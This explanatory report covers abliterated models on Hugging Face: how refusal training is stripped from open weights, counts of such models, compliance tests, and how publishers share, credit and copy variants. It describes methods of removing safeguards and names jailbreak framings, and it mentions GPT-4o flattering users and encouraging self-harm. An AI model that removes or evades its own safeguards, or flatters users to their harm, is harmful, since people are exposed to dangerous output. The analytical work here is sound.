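# Community-made abliterated models on Hugging Face and how they are shared and evaluated

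## What an abliterated model is and where it comes from

An abliterated model is a language model that someone has edited so that it seldom refuses a request. The edit changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The word "abliterated" comes from a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Ordinary chat models decline requests that their developers consider harmful, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but an abliterated copy will usually answer them. Independent contributors make most of these copies and publish them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, datasets and applications.

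The practice began in 2024. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models that year and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. They belong to a wider class of "uncensored" models, which contributors have altered by various methods to refuse less. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and that anyone can now run a capable model "for great things and terrible things".

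### Open weights and trained refusals

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machine and alter it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. A developer can instead keep the weights private and offer the model only through an app or a programming interface, as with ChatGPT and Claude. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most developers withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. The report, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights give researchers and small firms a model they could not afford to build, and let them keep sensitive data on their own computers.

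A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection of documents. A pretrained model doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request, so developers train it to do so afterwards. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a set of bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse similar requests. The training is imprecise, so the model still answers some harmful requests, and users complain that it refuses harmless ones.

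Developers of closed models also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. They can publish such filters with an open-weight model too, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can switch them off. That leaves the refusals trained into the weights. Nobody can switch these off like a filter, because no separate component holds them, but anyone who has the weights file can change the numbers in it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

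When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI can withdraw an update to a closed model. It did so after updating GPT-4o in April 2025, when outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

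### The 2024 finding

Until 2024, people usually removed refusals by training a model further. That year, a result from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs, suggested a more direct method. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (weights) and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, meaning one consistent pattern in the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Suppressing this pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

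The researchers took this as evidence that current safety training is brittle, while hobbyists adopted it as a technique. A first account of the work appeared in April 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. *What does abliteration actually cost* recounts that a contributor known as FailSpy packaged the finding into a software library. FailSpy also coined the name "abliteration". By late July, a search of Hugging Face returned about 500 models made this way, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi, according to *Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* (2024).

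Later research found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction. The directions for safety refusals were close to one another and further from those for other refusals, such as when a task is beyond the model's abilities or a question is too vague. Pushing a model along any of these directions still had much the same effect, a trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. This may be why abliteration works as often as it does, even though it assumes a single direction. The study also found that components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction, so a model labeled "abliterated" may still decline some requests, and the label doesn't indicate how many.

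### How abliteration differs from other ways round a refusal

People had been getting around refusals for well over a year before abliterated models appeared, mostly with jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak is wording that leads an unaltered model to answer a request it would normally decline, for example by setting the request in a film script or translating it into a language that was rare in the training data. The user has to repeat the trick in each conversation, and the developer of a closed model can train against it once it becomes known. Abliteration permanently changes the model's weights. The person who later types the question needs no skill, and anyone can pass on the altered file. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University study, distinguishes uncensored models from jailbroken ones by whether the model itself has been changed.

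Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, but it does so by training the model further on questions paired with compliant answers until it learns to answer rather than refuse. Eric Hartford used training data with the refusals removed to make Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which he released on Hugging Face in 2023. The method is cheap by industry standards. One team cited in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Abliteration does not require this retraining, and Arditi and colleagues describe their edit as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning.

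Contributors can also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into a new one. If one of the parent models seldom refuses, the merged model may seldom refuse too. Since the parents can be abliterated or fine-tuned, these categories overlap in practice, and a model's name on Hugging Face is an unreliable guide to how a contributor made it.

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests but adds no knowledge. The Combating Terrorism Center article argues that whether a model has dangerous information is a separate question from whether it will provide it. Abliteration affects only the model's willingness to provide it. A model that learned little chemistry in pretraining will know just as little afterwards, and may give a confident wrong answer where the original refused. Some evidence suggests that a model's recognition of harm is separate from its refusal. *Minionese*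 (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which a jailbreak suppressed a model's refusal but the model could still register the request as harmful internally. That experiment used prompts rather than edited weights, so it supports the distinction only indirectly.

The same distinction is why some researchers try to protect models by filtering the training data. An edit cannot release knowledge that a model never acquired. Casper and colleagues report that leaving out whole fields of science or engineering can build in more durable safeguards, but that filtering aimed at simpler behaviours, including the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Results have varied with how developers filter the data, and the approach also leaves the model without some useful knowledge.

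Sources disagree about whether abliteration also harms a model's other capabilities. Arditi and colleagues reported minimal effects. The Combating Terrorism Center article warns of measurable degradation in abliterated models, and of more uncertain results in the largest ones. Both can be right, because contributors use different methods on different models, with varying care.

### How Hugging Face organises what people share

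The Hugging Face Hub holds more than 2 million models by Hugging Face's own count. Each sits in a repository, an online folder with its own page that belongs to a user or an organisation. The repository contains the weights, supporting files and usually a model card, which is the description shown on the page. Hugging Face asks publishers, in its *Model Cards* documentation, to describe the model, its intended uses, its limitations and biases, and how they trained it. Because publishers write their own cards, the person who made an abliterated model is commonly also the person who reports how well the edit worked.

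Most repositories are open to anyone. A publisher who wants to know who is downloading a model can gate its repository, so that users must accept conditions or get approval before they can access the files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* says that users must share their username and email address with the publisher, who can ask for more information. The gate applies only to that repository, not to copies of the weights elsewhere. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that third parties who rehost a model under their own names need not ask for the credentials that the original developer required.

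The remaining obstacle for an ordinary user is the model's size, which quantization reduces. A quantized copy stores each weight at lower numerical precision, similar to rounding a number to fewer decimal places. The copy takes up less memory and runs faster, but it loses some accuracy, which most users tolerate. Many quantized copies come in a file format called GGUF, which helps a home computer use its ordinary memory when its graphics card doesn't have enough.

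### One model's route to a laptop

In an imagined case, the original model is Heron, a 12-billion-parameter model whose weights a company called Larkfield publishes on Hugging Face. Larkfield has trained Heron to refuse harmful requests, described its safety tests in the model card, and gated the repository so that users must accept a licence.

A week later, a contributor accepts the licence, downloads Heron and edits the weights so that it rarely refuses. She uploads the result to her own repository as Heron-abliterated, without a gate. On the model card, she links to Larkfield's page and reports that the variant declined 3 of 100 test requests. She chose the requests and decided what counted as declining. Larkfield had no part in this and may not know about it.

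At 16 bits per weight, the variant takes up about 24 gigabytes, too much for most laptops. A second contributor, who specialises in small copies, makes a version at 4 bits per weight, which needs about 6 gigabytes. He puts it in its own repository, following the advice in Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* to keep different weights apart. He also copies the claim about 3 refusals in 100 onto his model card, although nobody has tested the small copy. A student downloads it and runs it offline, so neither Larkfield nor Hugging Face can see what he asks.

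If Larkfield discovers a flaw in Heron and publishes a corrected version, the student's copy still has the flaw. If Hugging Face deletes the first contributor's repository, the small copy stays up until someone finds it too, and the file on the laptop remains even then.

### Three questions about the practice

Heron's route raises three questions: what people are sharing, whether a variant does what its publisher says, and who may restrict it.

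Abliterated variants are hard to count because the Hugging Face Hub contains originals, edits, merges and compressed copies of all of these, and contributors name them as they please. One edit can appear in a dozen repositories. A count based on names and tags will therefore include many near-duplicates and miss any altered model whose publisher did not advertise the alteration.

Publishers usually design and run the tests behind their claims themselves, and two honest testers can reach different figures for the same model because they judge refusals differently. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes "hedged compliance", in which a response opens with a refusal and then supplies the full content. A keyword classifier, a simple program that looks for set phrases such as an apology, could count that response as a refusal, while a person who read to the end would not. The opposite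 error is just as easy to make, since a response can avoid every stock phrase of refusal and still contain nothing useful.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. A hosting platform can remove a repository, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used abliteration program called Heretic, objects to restricting models. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. He is working to keep his program available in case platforms such as Hugging Face start removing abliterated models.

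## The 2025 census of modified models on Hugging Face

The most detailed count of altered models on Hugging Face dates from September 2025, when Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University found 8,608 repositories whose publishers seemed to advertise weakened safeguards. The count covers all uncensored models, not only abliterated ones. The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts and made up less than half a percent of the models on the site. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of these models on harmful requests. The journal *Future Internet* published his study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, in October 2025 and a two-page notice about it in January 2026.

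### How the search worked

Sokhansanj wrote a program that searched the names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for 18 words and word fragments. Some, such as "abliterat", "uncensored" and "decensor", refer directly to removing refusals, while others, such as "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay", have many other uses. The program then discarded duplicates and collected each repository's details, including its owner, dates, tags and list of files.

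A set of rules then removed anything that wasn't a text-generating language model, such as image generators, speech systems and models that only classify text. The rules kept any repository that was tagged for text generation or whose model type was unclear. No step checked whether anyone had altered a model's refusals. Sokhansanj inferred this from the publisher's wording, except for the 20 models he later tested.

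That inference is weakest for "roleplay". Many people want a chatbot that can play a fictional character, and a contributor can train a model to do this without changing its refusals. The search would find such a model as readily as one with no safeguards. The keyword "freed" may also have matched the account name FreedomIntelligence, which starts with the same five letters. That account ranks ninth by downloads in a chart in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which Sokhansanj posted a month before the article. If the search found the account this way, it would have counted every language model there, altered or not.

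Sokhansanj acknowledges that the search also misses altered models that their publishers don't label as such. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, calls finding them on a large scale the biggest barrier to studying them. Explicit labels can also be wrong. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* selects 23 supposedly abliterated variants of a Google model and reports that some "are not abliterations at all".

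Sokhansanj doesn't estimate how much false matches inflate the total or how much missed models reduce it, so the figure of 8,608 is a count of repositories that use certain words. He published his data, and his program recorded which keyword found which repository, so another researcher could repeat the count without "roleplay" and see how far it falls.

### Which models people alter

The number of new uncensored models rose after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and grew fastest in the second half of 2024. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj links to developers releasing fewer notable new models for people to alter.

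Llama models account for about half of the repositories, but their lead has narrowed. Through the end of February 2025, they made up 65.7% of the uncensored repositories in the main model families, and Alibaba's Qwen made up 16.6%. Among repositories published from March onwards, Llama's share was 45.0% and Qwen's was 32.1%. The share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, while that of Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but the count can't confirm this because contributors may have been less interested in Phi.

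### Who publishes them

A few accounts receive most of the downloads. The top 5 accounts have 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track, the top 10 have 76.8% and the top 20 have 85.8%. The abstract says "the top 5% of providers" instead of the top 5, almost certainly by mistake. The body of the article makes clear that the figure refers to five accounts, and 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts, which could not have a smaller share than the top 20.

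The largest account, mradermacher, appears to belong to one person. It hosts 1,593 of the repositories (18.5%) and has 21.5% of the downloads. Sokhansanj thinks this concentration suggests that making reliable uncensored models requires expertise and that users prefer publishers with a reputation.

The names of the 20 models he tested suggest another explanation. Nine came from two accounts, mradermacher and tensorblock, and all nine were in GGUF, a file format used to run models on home computers. Both tensorblock names include the name of another account, apparently the one that first published the variant. TheBloke, another account near the top of the download chart, became popular for making quantized copies of other people's models. These accounts are large mainly because they convert models in bulk, so the download shares are better evidence of who distributes uncensored models than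 of who alters them.

Sokhansanj argues that this concentration makes it possible to engage with the few people responsible. But if the busiest accounts mostly repackage models, an agreement with them would reduce the supply of convenient copies but wouldn't stop the people who make the edits.

### What a download count measures

The 8,608 repositories had about 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than one popular original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million at the time. Hugging Face hid or did not record the download count for 837 of the repositories.

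Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and publishes no figures per user. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again for each new server, so one person can account for dozens of downloads. A repository can also contain several versions of a model, and the count does not show which one people wanted.

If a company downloads a model once and offers it to customers online, the download count doesn't include those customers' use. Sokhansanj thinks this matters little for uncensored models, because he found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hosted models. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites and copies that people share directly. It measures distribution through Hugging Face and can't be converted into a number of users.

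### Files for home computers

At least 4,609 of the repositories (53.5%) contain GGUF files. The most common model size is about 8.1 billion parameters, found in about 1,750 repositories, and the most common storage size is 15.8 gigabytes. A model that size fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

It is less clear which versions people download. Sokhansanj could classify 5,749 of the repositories by numerical precision. Of these, 47.5% appeared to hold quantized copies, but those received only 10.1% of the downloads. He concluded that people mostly download models at full or nearly full precision and that the many quantized copies get little use.

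His own data cast doubt on this. He put every repository with no stated precision into the full-precision group, which he labelled "32-bit" while warning that the label was unreliable. In a chart in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, GGUF files account for about 24.5 million of the 29.6 million downloads in this part of the analysis. Only 3.4 million downloads fall outside the "32-bit" group, so more than 21 million GGUF downloads must be inside it. GGUF files are usually quantized, so much of the apparent demand for full precision is probably demand for smaller copies whose names don't give a number of bits. The text of both versions puts GGUF downloads at 2.76 million, but only the chart's higher figure fits the chart's totals.

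### The test of 20 models

Sokhansanj tested 20 variants and five original models to find out whether the variants refuse less. He reports using 50 test requests, but the article's appendix lists 49. He had DeepSeek's R1 model draft the requests, then revised them. He avoided well-known sets of harmful requests because contributors may have used those to make their variants.

Twelve of the printed requests are general, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Another 14 concern conduct that EU law restricts, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. The remaining 23 relate to Chinese rules, and many readers elsewhere would not consider all of them harmful. They include requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and for advice on organising an unauthorised strike.

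A judge model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance, full compliance, gibberish or a technical error. Sokhansanj included both partial and full compliance in the compliance rate. Partial compliance can mean a few vague sentences that technically answer the request but give no real guidance. Leaving partial compliance out of the rate would lower it by as much as 17 percentage points for some models in the preprint.

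On average, the variants complied with 80.0% of the requests and the original models with 19.2%. Compliance rose most for directly harmful instructions, including fraud, from almost nothing to more than 75%. It changed least for requests for biased content. Some of the narrower categories contain a single request, so the original models' average in those categories comes from only five responses.

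The test included the originals of only a few variants, so the two averages don't compare the same models before and after an edit. Among the pairs it did include, the preprint's scores show that the effect varied widely. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4% of requests and its abliterated variant with 67%. One variant of Qwen2.5-32B complied with 82%, up from 12% for the original. A DeepSeek model rose only from 41% to 59%, partly because the original already refused fewer requests than the Qwen models. One supposedly uncensored variant complied with 35%, less than the original DeepSeek model.

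The choice of requests also affected the averages. The preprint groups the variants into six families by original model, and all six complied more often with the requests about Chinese rules than with the general ones. Mistral variants, for example, complied with 94% of the requests about Chinese rules and 76% of the general ones, while Llama variants complied with 56% and 35%. A test with fewer requests about China would probably have produced a lower average for the variants.

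A different judge would also change the measured compliance rates. Using a DeepSeek model as the judge, the preprint reports 74.1% for the same 20 variants and 18.8% for the originals. For the article, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses himself and compared five possible judges with his own decisions. The DeepSeek judge agreed with him on whether a response complied in 89.0% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 99.7%, so he switched to GPT-5. A Llama model had the lowest agreement, at 68.3%. Sokhansanj was the only labeller, so the comparison shows how well each judge reproduced one person's decisions. Even so, the gap between variants and originals is far too large for a change of judge to explain.

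### Model size made little difference

Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a variant's size and its compliance rate. In the preprint, one variant with 14 billion parameters complied with 88% of requests, while the largest, with 70 billion, complied with 57%. Compression did not prevent compliance, as a quantized copy had the second-highest rate. He suggests that the method of alteration matters more than model size.

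The sample is too narrow to establish this in general. The smallest variant has 14 billion parameters, so the test included none of the 8-billion-parameter models that dominate the census. Half of the variants have "Qwen" in their names, and the two largest derive from Llama, whose variants tended to comply less. With so few models, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the original model or the contributor's method. Fifteen of the 20 variants have "abliterated" in their names, but some of these had further training, so the averages don't isolate the effect of abliteration.

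Sokhansanj also claims that uncensored models perform comparably on harmless tasks, but the test included no such tasks. The claim is based on earlier research and on how few of the variants' responses failed (0.6% were errors and 2.6% were nonsense). These low rates rule out widespread breakdown, but the variants could still have given wrong answers.

### One edit, many repositories

Later counts differ widely, partly because one edit can lead to many repositories. In the hypothetical Heron example, one contributor published Heron-abliterated and a second published a small copy of it. Suppose a third person, who converts popular models in bulk, uploads another set of small copies, and a fourth uploads a version for Apple computers. All four repositories would have "abliterated" in their names, though only the first contributor edited the model's behavior.

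A fifth person then merges Heron-abliterated with a story-writing model, calls the result Nightjar and tags it "roleplay". A sixth publishes a small copy of Nightjar with the same tag, so one edit has now led to six repositories.

Two more people start from the original Heron. One trains it to play fictional characters, tags it "roleplay" and leaves its refusals intact. The other abliterates it but publishes it as Heron-Plus without mentioning the edit.

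A search for "abliterated" finds four repositories, and Sokhansanj's keywords find seven. Seven repositories do contain an altered model, but his keywords match the character-playing model that still refuses and miss Heron-Plus. Neither search shows that only two people abliterated any models.

### Why the newer counts disagree

By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. An online catalogue devoted to abliterated models lists more than 15,000, from over 3,600 authors. Together with the figures that NPR reported, this gives five counts:

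| Date | Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching any of 18 keywords | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Stokel-Walker |
| Updated hourly | Over 15,000 | Abliterated models, including repackaged copies | Online catalogue |

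The 2025 census found more models than either of the two dated counts from 2026, but this doesn't mean the number fell. Sokhansanj used a much longer list of keywords, including "roleplay", and searched model cards as well as names and tags. The July 2026 count covers only three tags. One of them, "heretic", refers to Weidmann's abliteration program and wasn't among Sokhansanj's keywords, so repeating his search unchanged would miss any model that carries only that label.

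The catalogue's total is much higher largely because its compilers try to record every quantized copy and repackaged version. They also include some models that contributors altered by fine-tuning. In the Heron example, they would count the small copies and the Apple version separately, while a count of distinct edits would count them as one.

The two NPR figures are the easiest to compare because both refer to abliterated models on Hugging Face. They suggest a tenfold increase in about two years. The increase is probably real, because new programs have made abliteration much easier. But neither NPR nor Stokel-Walker explains how they counted, and bulk conversion adds repositories without adding newly edited models. WXXI News also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber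 models stripped of their safeguards by other methods.

The author counts have the same weakness. The 1,303 accounts in the census and the 3,600 authors in the catalogue include people who only convert other people's variants, and one person can run several accounts. The number of people who actually abliterate models must therefore be smaller than the catalogue's total, but it can't be determined from these counts.

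## How one publisher, huihui-ai, releases its variants

The prolific publisher huihui-ai has released abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama and Z.ai's GLM models. It makes the edits itself, unlike accounts that mainly convert other people's variants. Downloaders mostly rely on the model card to learn about a particular variant.

### What a release contains

The model card for huihui-ai's *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*, a variant of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, is typical. The name adds "abliterated" to the original model's name, and the first line of the description links to the original's page. huihui-ai calls the work "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation to remove refusals" and links to a public code project that explains the method. The rest of the page is mostly sample code, a short table of test results and a request for bitcoin donations.

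The repository is gated, and users must accept six warnings to gain access. huihui-ai tells users that it has significantly reduced the model's safety filtering, that the output may be unsuitable for children or public settings, and that they should use the model for research and testing rather than in commercial products. It advises them to monitor the output and check it by hand. It makes users "solely responsible for any consequences" and accepts no responsibility itself. In a separate note, huihui-ai asks readers to use a newer version, v2, instead.

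huihui-ai has used the word "crude" for a long time. It appears on an early card, huihui-ai's *phi-4-abliterated*, and again on a 2026 card that Interfaze's *Huihui GLM 5.2 Abliterated GGUF* reproduces. Because the sentence hardly changes from one release to the next, readers can't use it to tell a careful edit from a careless one. On the Qwen3-14B card, huihui-ai follows it with a claim to have used "a new and faster method, which yields better results", without explaining what was new.

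The publisher of *GLM-5.1-Abliterated* quoted the word "crude" to criticize huihui-ai's version of the same model and presented its own as better. Standard benchmark results for *GLM-5.1-Abliterated* were still awaiting outside evaluation.

### Credit and disclosure of the method

Publishers credit the original model more consistently than they do anything else. huihui-ai links to it in the text of its cards and, in *Huihui-Qwen3.5-27B-abliterated*, also names it in the metadata that Hugging Face uses to show which model a variant comes from. Crediting the original takes little effort and helps people find the variant, since they usually search for the original's name.

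huihui-ai has not credited the method consistently. An older card thanked FailSpy for "the original code and technique", and that text remains in a copy that another account, A459, published as *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated*. huihui-ai's later cards link to a different developer's code project and don't mention FailSpy.

Weidmann's program Heretic makes giving credit almost automatic. Its documentation includes a request to cite the program and the research behind it. The program also drafts the opening of a model card, with links to the original model and to Heretic, the settings used, and a table comparing the variant with the original. Publishers give credit unless they delete this text. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google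 models in minutes* (2026). If he is right, Heretic's template has influenced the information on thousands of model cards.

Other publishers keep their methods private. The most popular example is HauhauCS, whose 22 models had more than 5 million combined monthly downloads in April 2026, according to dreamfast's *reaper-abliteration analysis*. When someone on Hugging Face asked how the models were made, HauhauCS replied, "my own private methods and tools".

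dreamfast disputes the word "own". The analysis examines a deleted software package, reaper-abliteration, which carries HauhauCS's name, and argues that its author copied Heretic and changed the names of some parts. Of the 32 phrases that Heretic uses to recognise a refusal, 30 appear in the package letter for letter, including odd fragments such as "violat". The two programs also share 31 function names. Weidmann examined the code and called it plagiarism. Heretic's licence, the AGPL, lets anyone modify the program, but they must keep its copyright notice and release their version under the same licence. Weidmann says the package did neither.

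The similarities are strong evidence that the package derives from Heretic. The evidence that HauhauCS used the package to make the published models is weaker. HauhauCS never publicly named the tool, and dreamfast assumes the connection because of the name on the package and because its release dates match the models'.

### Test results

Publishers often leave out test results. huihui-ai gives some for Qwen3-14B-abliterated, but the model cards for its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 variant and its Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated include none.

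For the 14-billion-parameter model, huihui-ai tested its variant and Alibaba's original on 320 harmful instructions and counted a response as "passed" if a simple automatic check did not flag it. The variant passed on all 320 and the original on 246, or 76.9%. The check probably missed many refusals, because an earlier Qwen model of the same size complied with only 4% of requests in Sokhansanj's test. His requests were different, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

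This is most likely because the check covered only the start of each response. According to the log on the card, the variant processed all 320 instructions in 143 seconds, less than half a second each, which leaves little time for a full answer. huihui-ai calls the test "only a simple judgment" that "does not represent the actual result" and suggests allowing longer responses.

In v2, huihui-ai changed the edit "to eliminate the problem of garbled codes", according to the model card, which survives in the publisher's *Qwen3 14B* repository on another platform. The first version had therefore passed every test item even though it sometimes produced garbled text, which a check for refusals can't detect.

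HauhauCS reports better numbers than huihui-ai but gives less support for them. According to dreamfast, every HauhauCS card claims "0/465 refusals, zero capability loss". If the requests were a random sample of those that people might make, and the judging were perfect, no refusals in 465 requests would suggest a true refusal rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. No refusals in 32 would only suggest a rate below about 9%. But a test that a publisher designs and marks alone meets neither condition, and adding requests can't correct for a poor judge. huihui-ai published its test requests and checking code, so anyone can find the weaknesses in its result.

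Some publishers state these limits themselves. 0xdfi reports that *GLM-5.2-QuantTrio-Abliterated* refused none of 32 questions and answered 11 of 12 correctly on a short capability test, and adds that the unmodified model missed the same question. The model card describes the results as specific to that version and "not a universal guarantee". Twelve questions are far too few to detect a modest loss of ability, but the comparison with the original shows that the one mistake wasn't new.

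### Warnings, gates and corrections

huihui-ai's warnings were a later addition. The early Phi card has none, and neither does huihui-ai's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M-abliterated*. The six warnings on the Qwen3 cards then reappear word for word on the 2026 card for the Qwen3.5 variant. They tell a newcomer what kind of model this is, but nothing about the particular release, such as which requests it still refuses or whether its answers have become less accurate. The disclaimer mainly protects the publisher.

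huihui-ai asks users to share contact details and accept the warnings to get through its access gate, while the publisher of *GLM-5.2-Int4-Int8Mix-Abliterated* has users fill in a form with a name and email address. These details are little evidence of what someone intends to do with a model, and huihui-ai's card for Qwen3-14B-abliterated points to a copy on another service, where the gate doesn't apply.

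Gating also makes a repository harder to copy. Hugging Face has a button that copies a whole repository to another account almost instantly, but according to its *Next Steps* page, the button doesn't work on gated repositories. Someone can still download the files and upload them again, but that takes more effort, especially for large models.

When a release is faulty, huihui-ai publishes a new version and leaves the old one online with a notice. This lets people compare versions and keeps those who depend on a file from losing it without warning. But the notice on the first Qwen3-14B variant doesn't mention garbled text, so a reader might think v2 is an optional improvement. The old version still had 137 downloads in the month before someone saved the page. A459's copy of the older Qwen2.5 variant carries a similar notice, so that account is distributing a version its maker had already replaced.

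### A faulty release and its copies

Other accounts copied a variant of Z.ai's GLM-5 that its maker doesn't trust. An account named skyblanket published the variant, which has 744 billion parameters. Its card begins with advice that almost certainly came from skyblanket, "wont recommend using this, please let me know if u do", but doesn't explain what is wrong. The card for a compressed version of the same edit, *GLM-5 744B Abliterated (FP8)*, apparently by the same person, reads "This doesnt work". That version still had 88 downloads in a month.

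Other accounts then published the main variant under their own names. CodeDoes's *GLM-5 Abliterated (BF16)* is a duplicate of skyblanket's repository, according to its file history. The cards for kepom's *GLM-5-abliterated*, which had 65 downloads in a month, and rbinrs's *GLM-5-abliterated*, which had 3, also have the same text word for word. Both cards name Z.ai's GLM-5 as the original and leave out skyblanket. GabriellSaid's *GLM-5 Abliterated (BF16)* has the same opening.

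The copied warning is useful, but its "me" now refers to the wrong person. Someone who follows the advice would report a problem to kepom, who may know nothing about how skyblanket made the edit.

The company Zen LM went further and renamed the variant *Zen4 Titan*. Its card describes a "frontier" model with 744 billion parameters and lists Zen LM and Hanzo AI as the creators. The repository does not hold the weights. The card cites storage constraints and directs users to skyblanket's repository for them, but omits the advice against using them. Zen LM has also released huihui-ai's work under new names that don't indicate its source. The page for *zen4-nano* identifies it as a duplicate of a small huihui-ai variant, and the metadata for *zen4-pro* lists another as its source.

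These copies can mislead people about how much choice they have. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5*, one user answered a request for an abliterated GLM-5 with links to five repositories, including skyblanket's, two of the copies and Zen4 Titan. Another user replied that most were copies of the first. The five repositories therefore contained perhaps one or two distinct edits, and the maker of the best-documented one advised against it.

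Hugging Face's tool for duplicating models compresses the record of earlier changes into a single entry. The copy may still identify its immediate source, as CodeDoes's does, but it no longer shows what the first publisher changed or when. Downloading the files and uploading them again also loses this history, and may leave no link to the source.

Matching cards don't prove that the files match either. An account could copy skyblanket's text and attach different weights, or copy the weights and write a new card. Someone could check whether kepom's weights are skyblanket's by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, but the comparison would not show who made them first.

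### Risks to the person who downloads

Released files can be broken, as with the GLM-5 variant and the first Qwen3-14B variant, whose makers acknowledged faults. The GLM-5 files take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a person who overlooks the warning wastes a lot of time and storage before discovering the problem.

The repository that preserves huihui-ai's card for v2 is also clearly mislabelled. It has the name of Alibaba's unmodified model, Qwen3 14B, so either the name or the card is wrong. Someone who relies on the name alone could put a model without its usual refusals into a public product. CyberNeurova gave one abliterated variant a repository name similar to that of an ordinary compressed copy, but its card describes the edit.

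A downloaded copy can also differ from the one that someone tested. To make *Huihui-GLM-5.1-abliterated-MLX-3.9bit*, spicyneuron combined parts of several compressed versions of a huihui-ai variant and compressed the result again for Apple computers. It had 1,213 downloads in a month. spicyneuron measured how much the copy's predictions had changed, but only by comparing it with the largest version that would run on the available machine, and warns that the true difference is greater.

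Compression can affect refusals as well as accuracy. CyberNeurova reports that its less compressed version refused fewer requests than a smaller one in every category it tested. This is one publisher's measurement of its own files, but it gives a reason not to apply one version's refusal rate to another. Compression also makes huihui-ai's GLM-5.2 release harder to assess. Huihui-ai edited files that another publisher, Unsloth, had already compressed, so any comparison with Z.ai's full-precision model would combine the effects of compression and abliteration.

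Unsafe file formats may pose a risk. Many repositories store weights as safetensors, a format designed to hold only numbers and descriptions of them. The older ".pt" format can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, so a malicious publisher could use it to attack the user's computer. On the card for its 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 variant, huihui-ai refers users to an extra ".pt" file. The sample code on both Qwen3 cards also lets the loading program run any code that comes with the model.

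Both practices are common in legitimate research, and neither is evidence of an attack. But users have to trust the account that supplies the files, and someone who trusts huihui-ai has less reason to trust an unknown account that has reposted its work under the same model card.

### What the original model's licence demands

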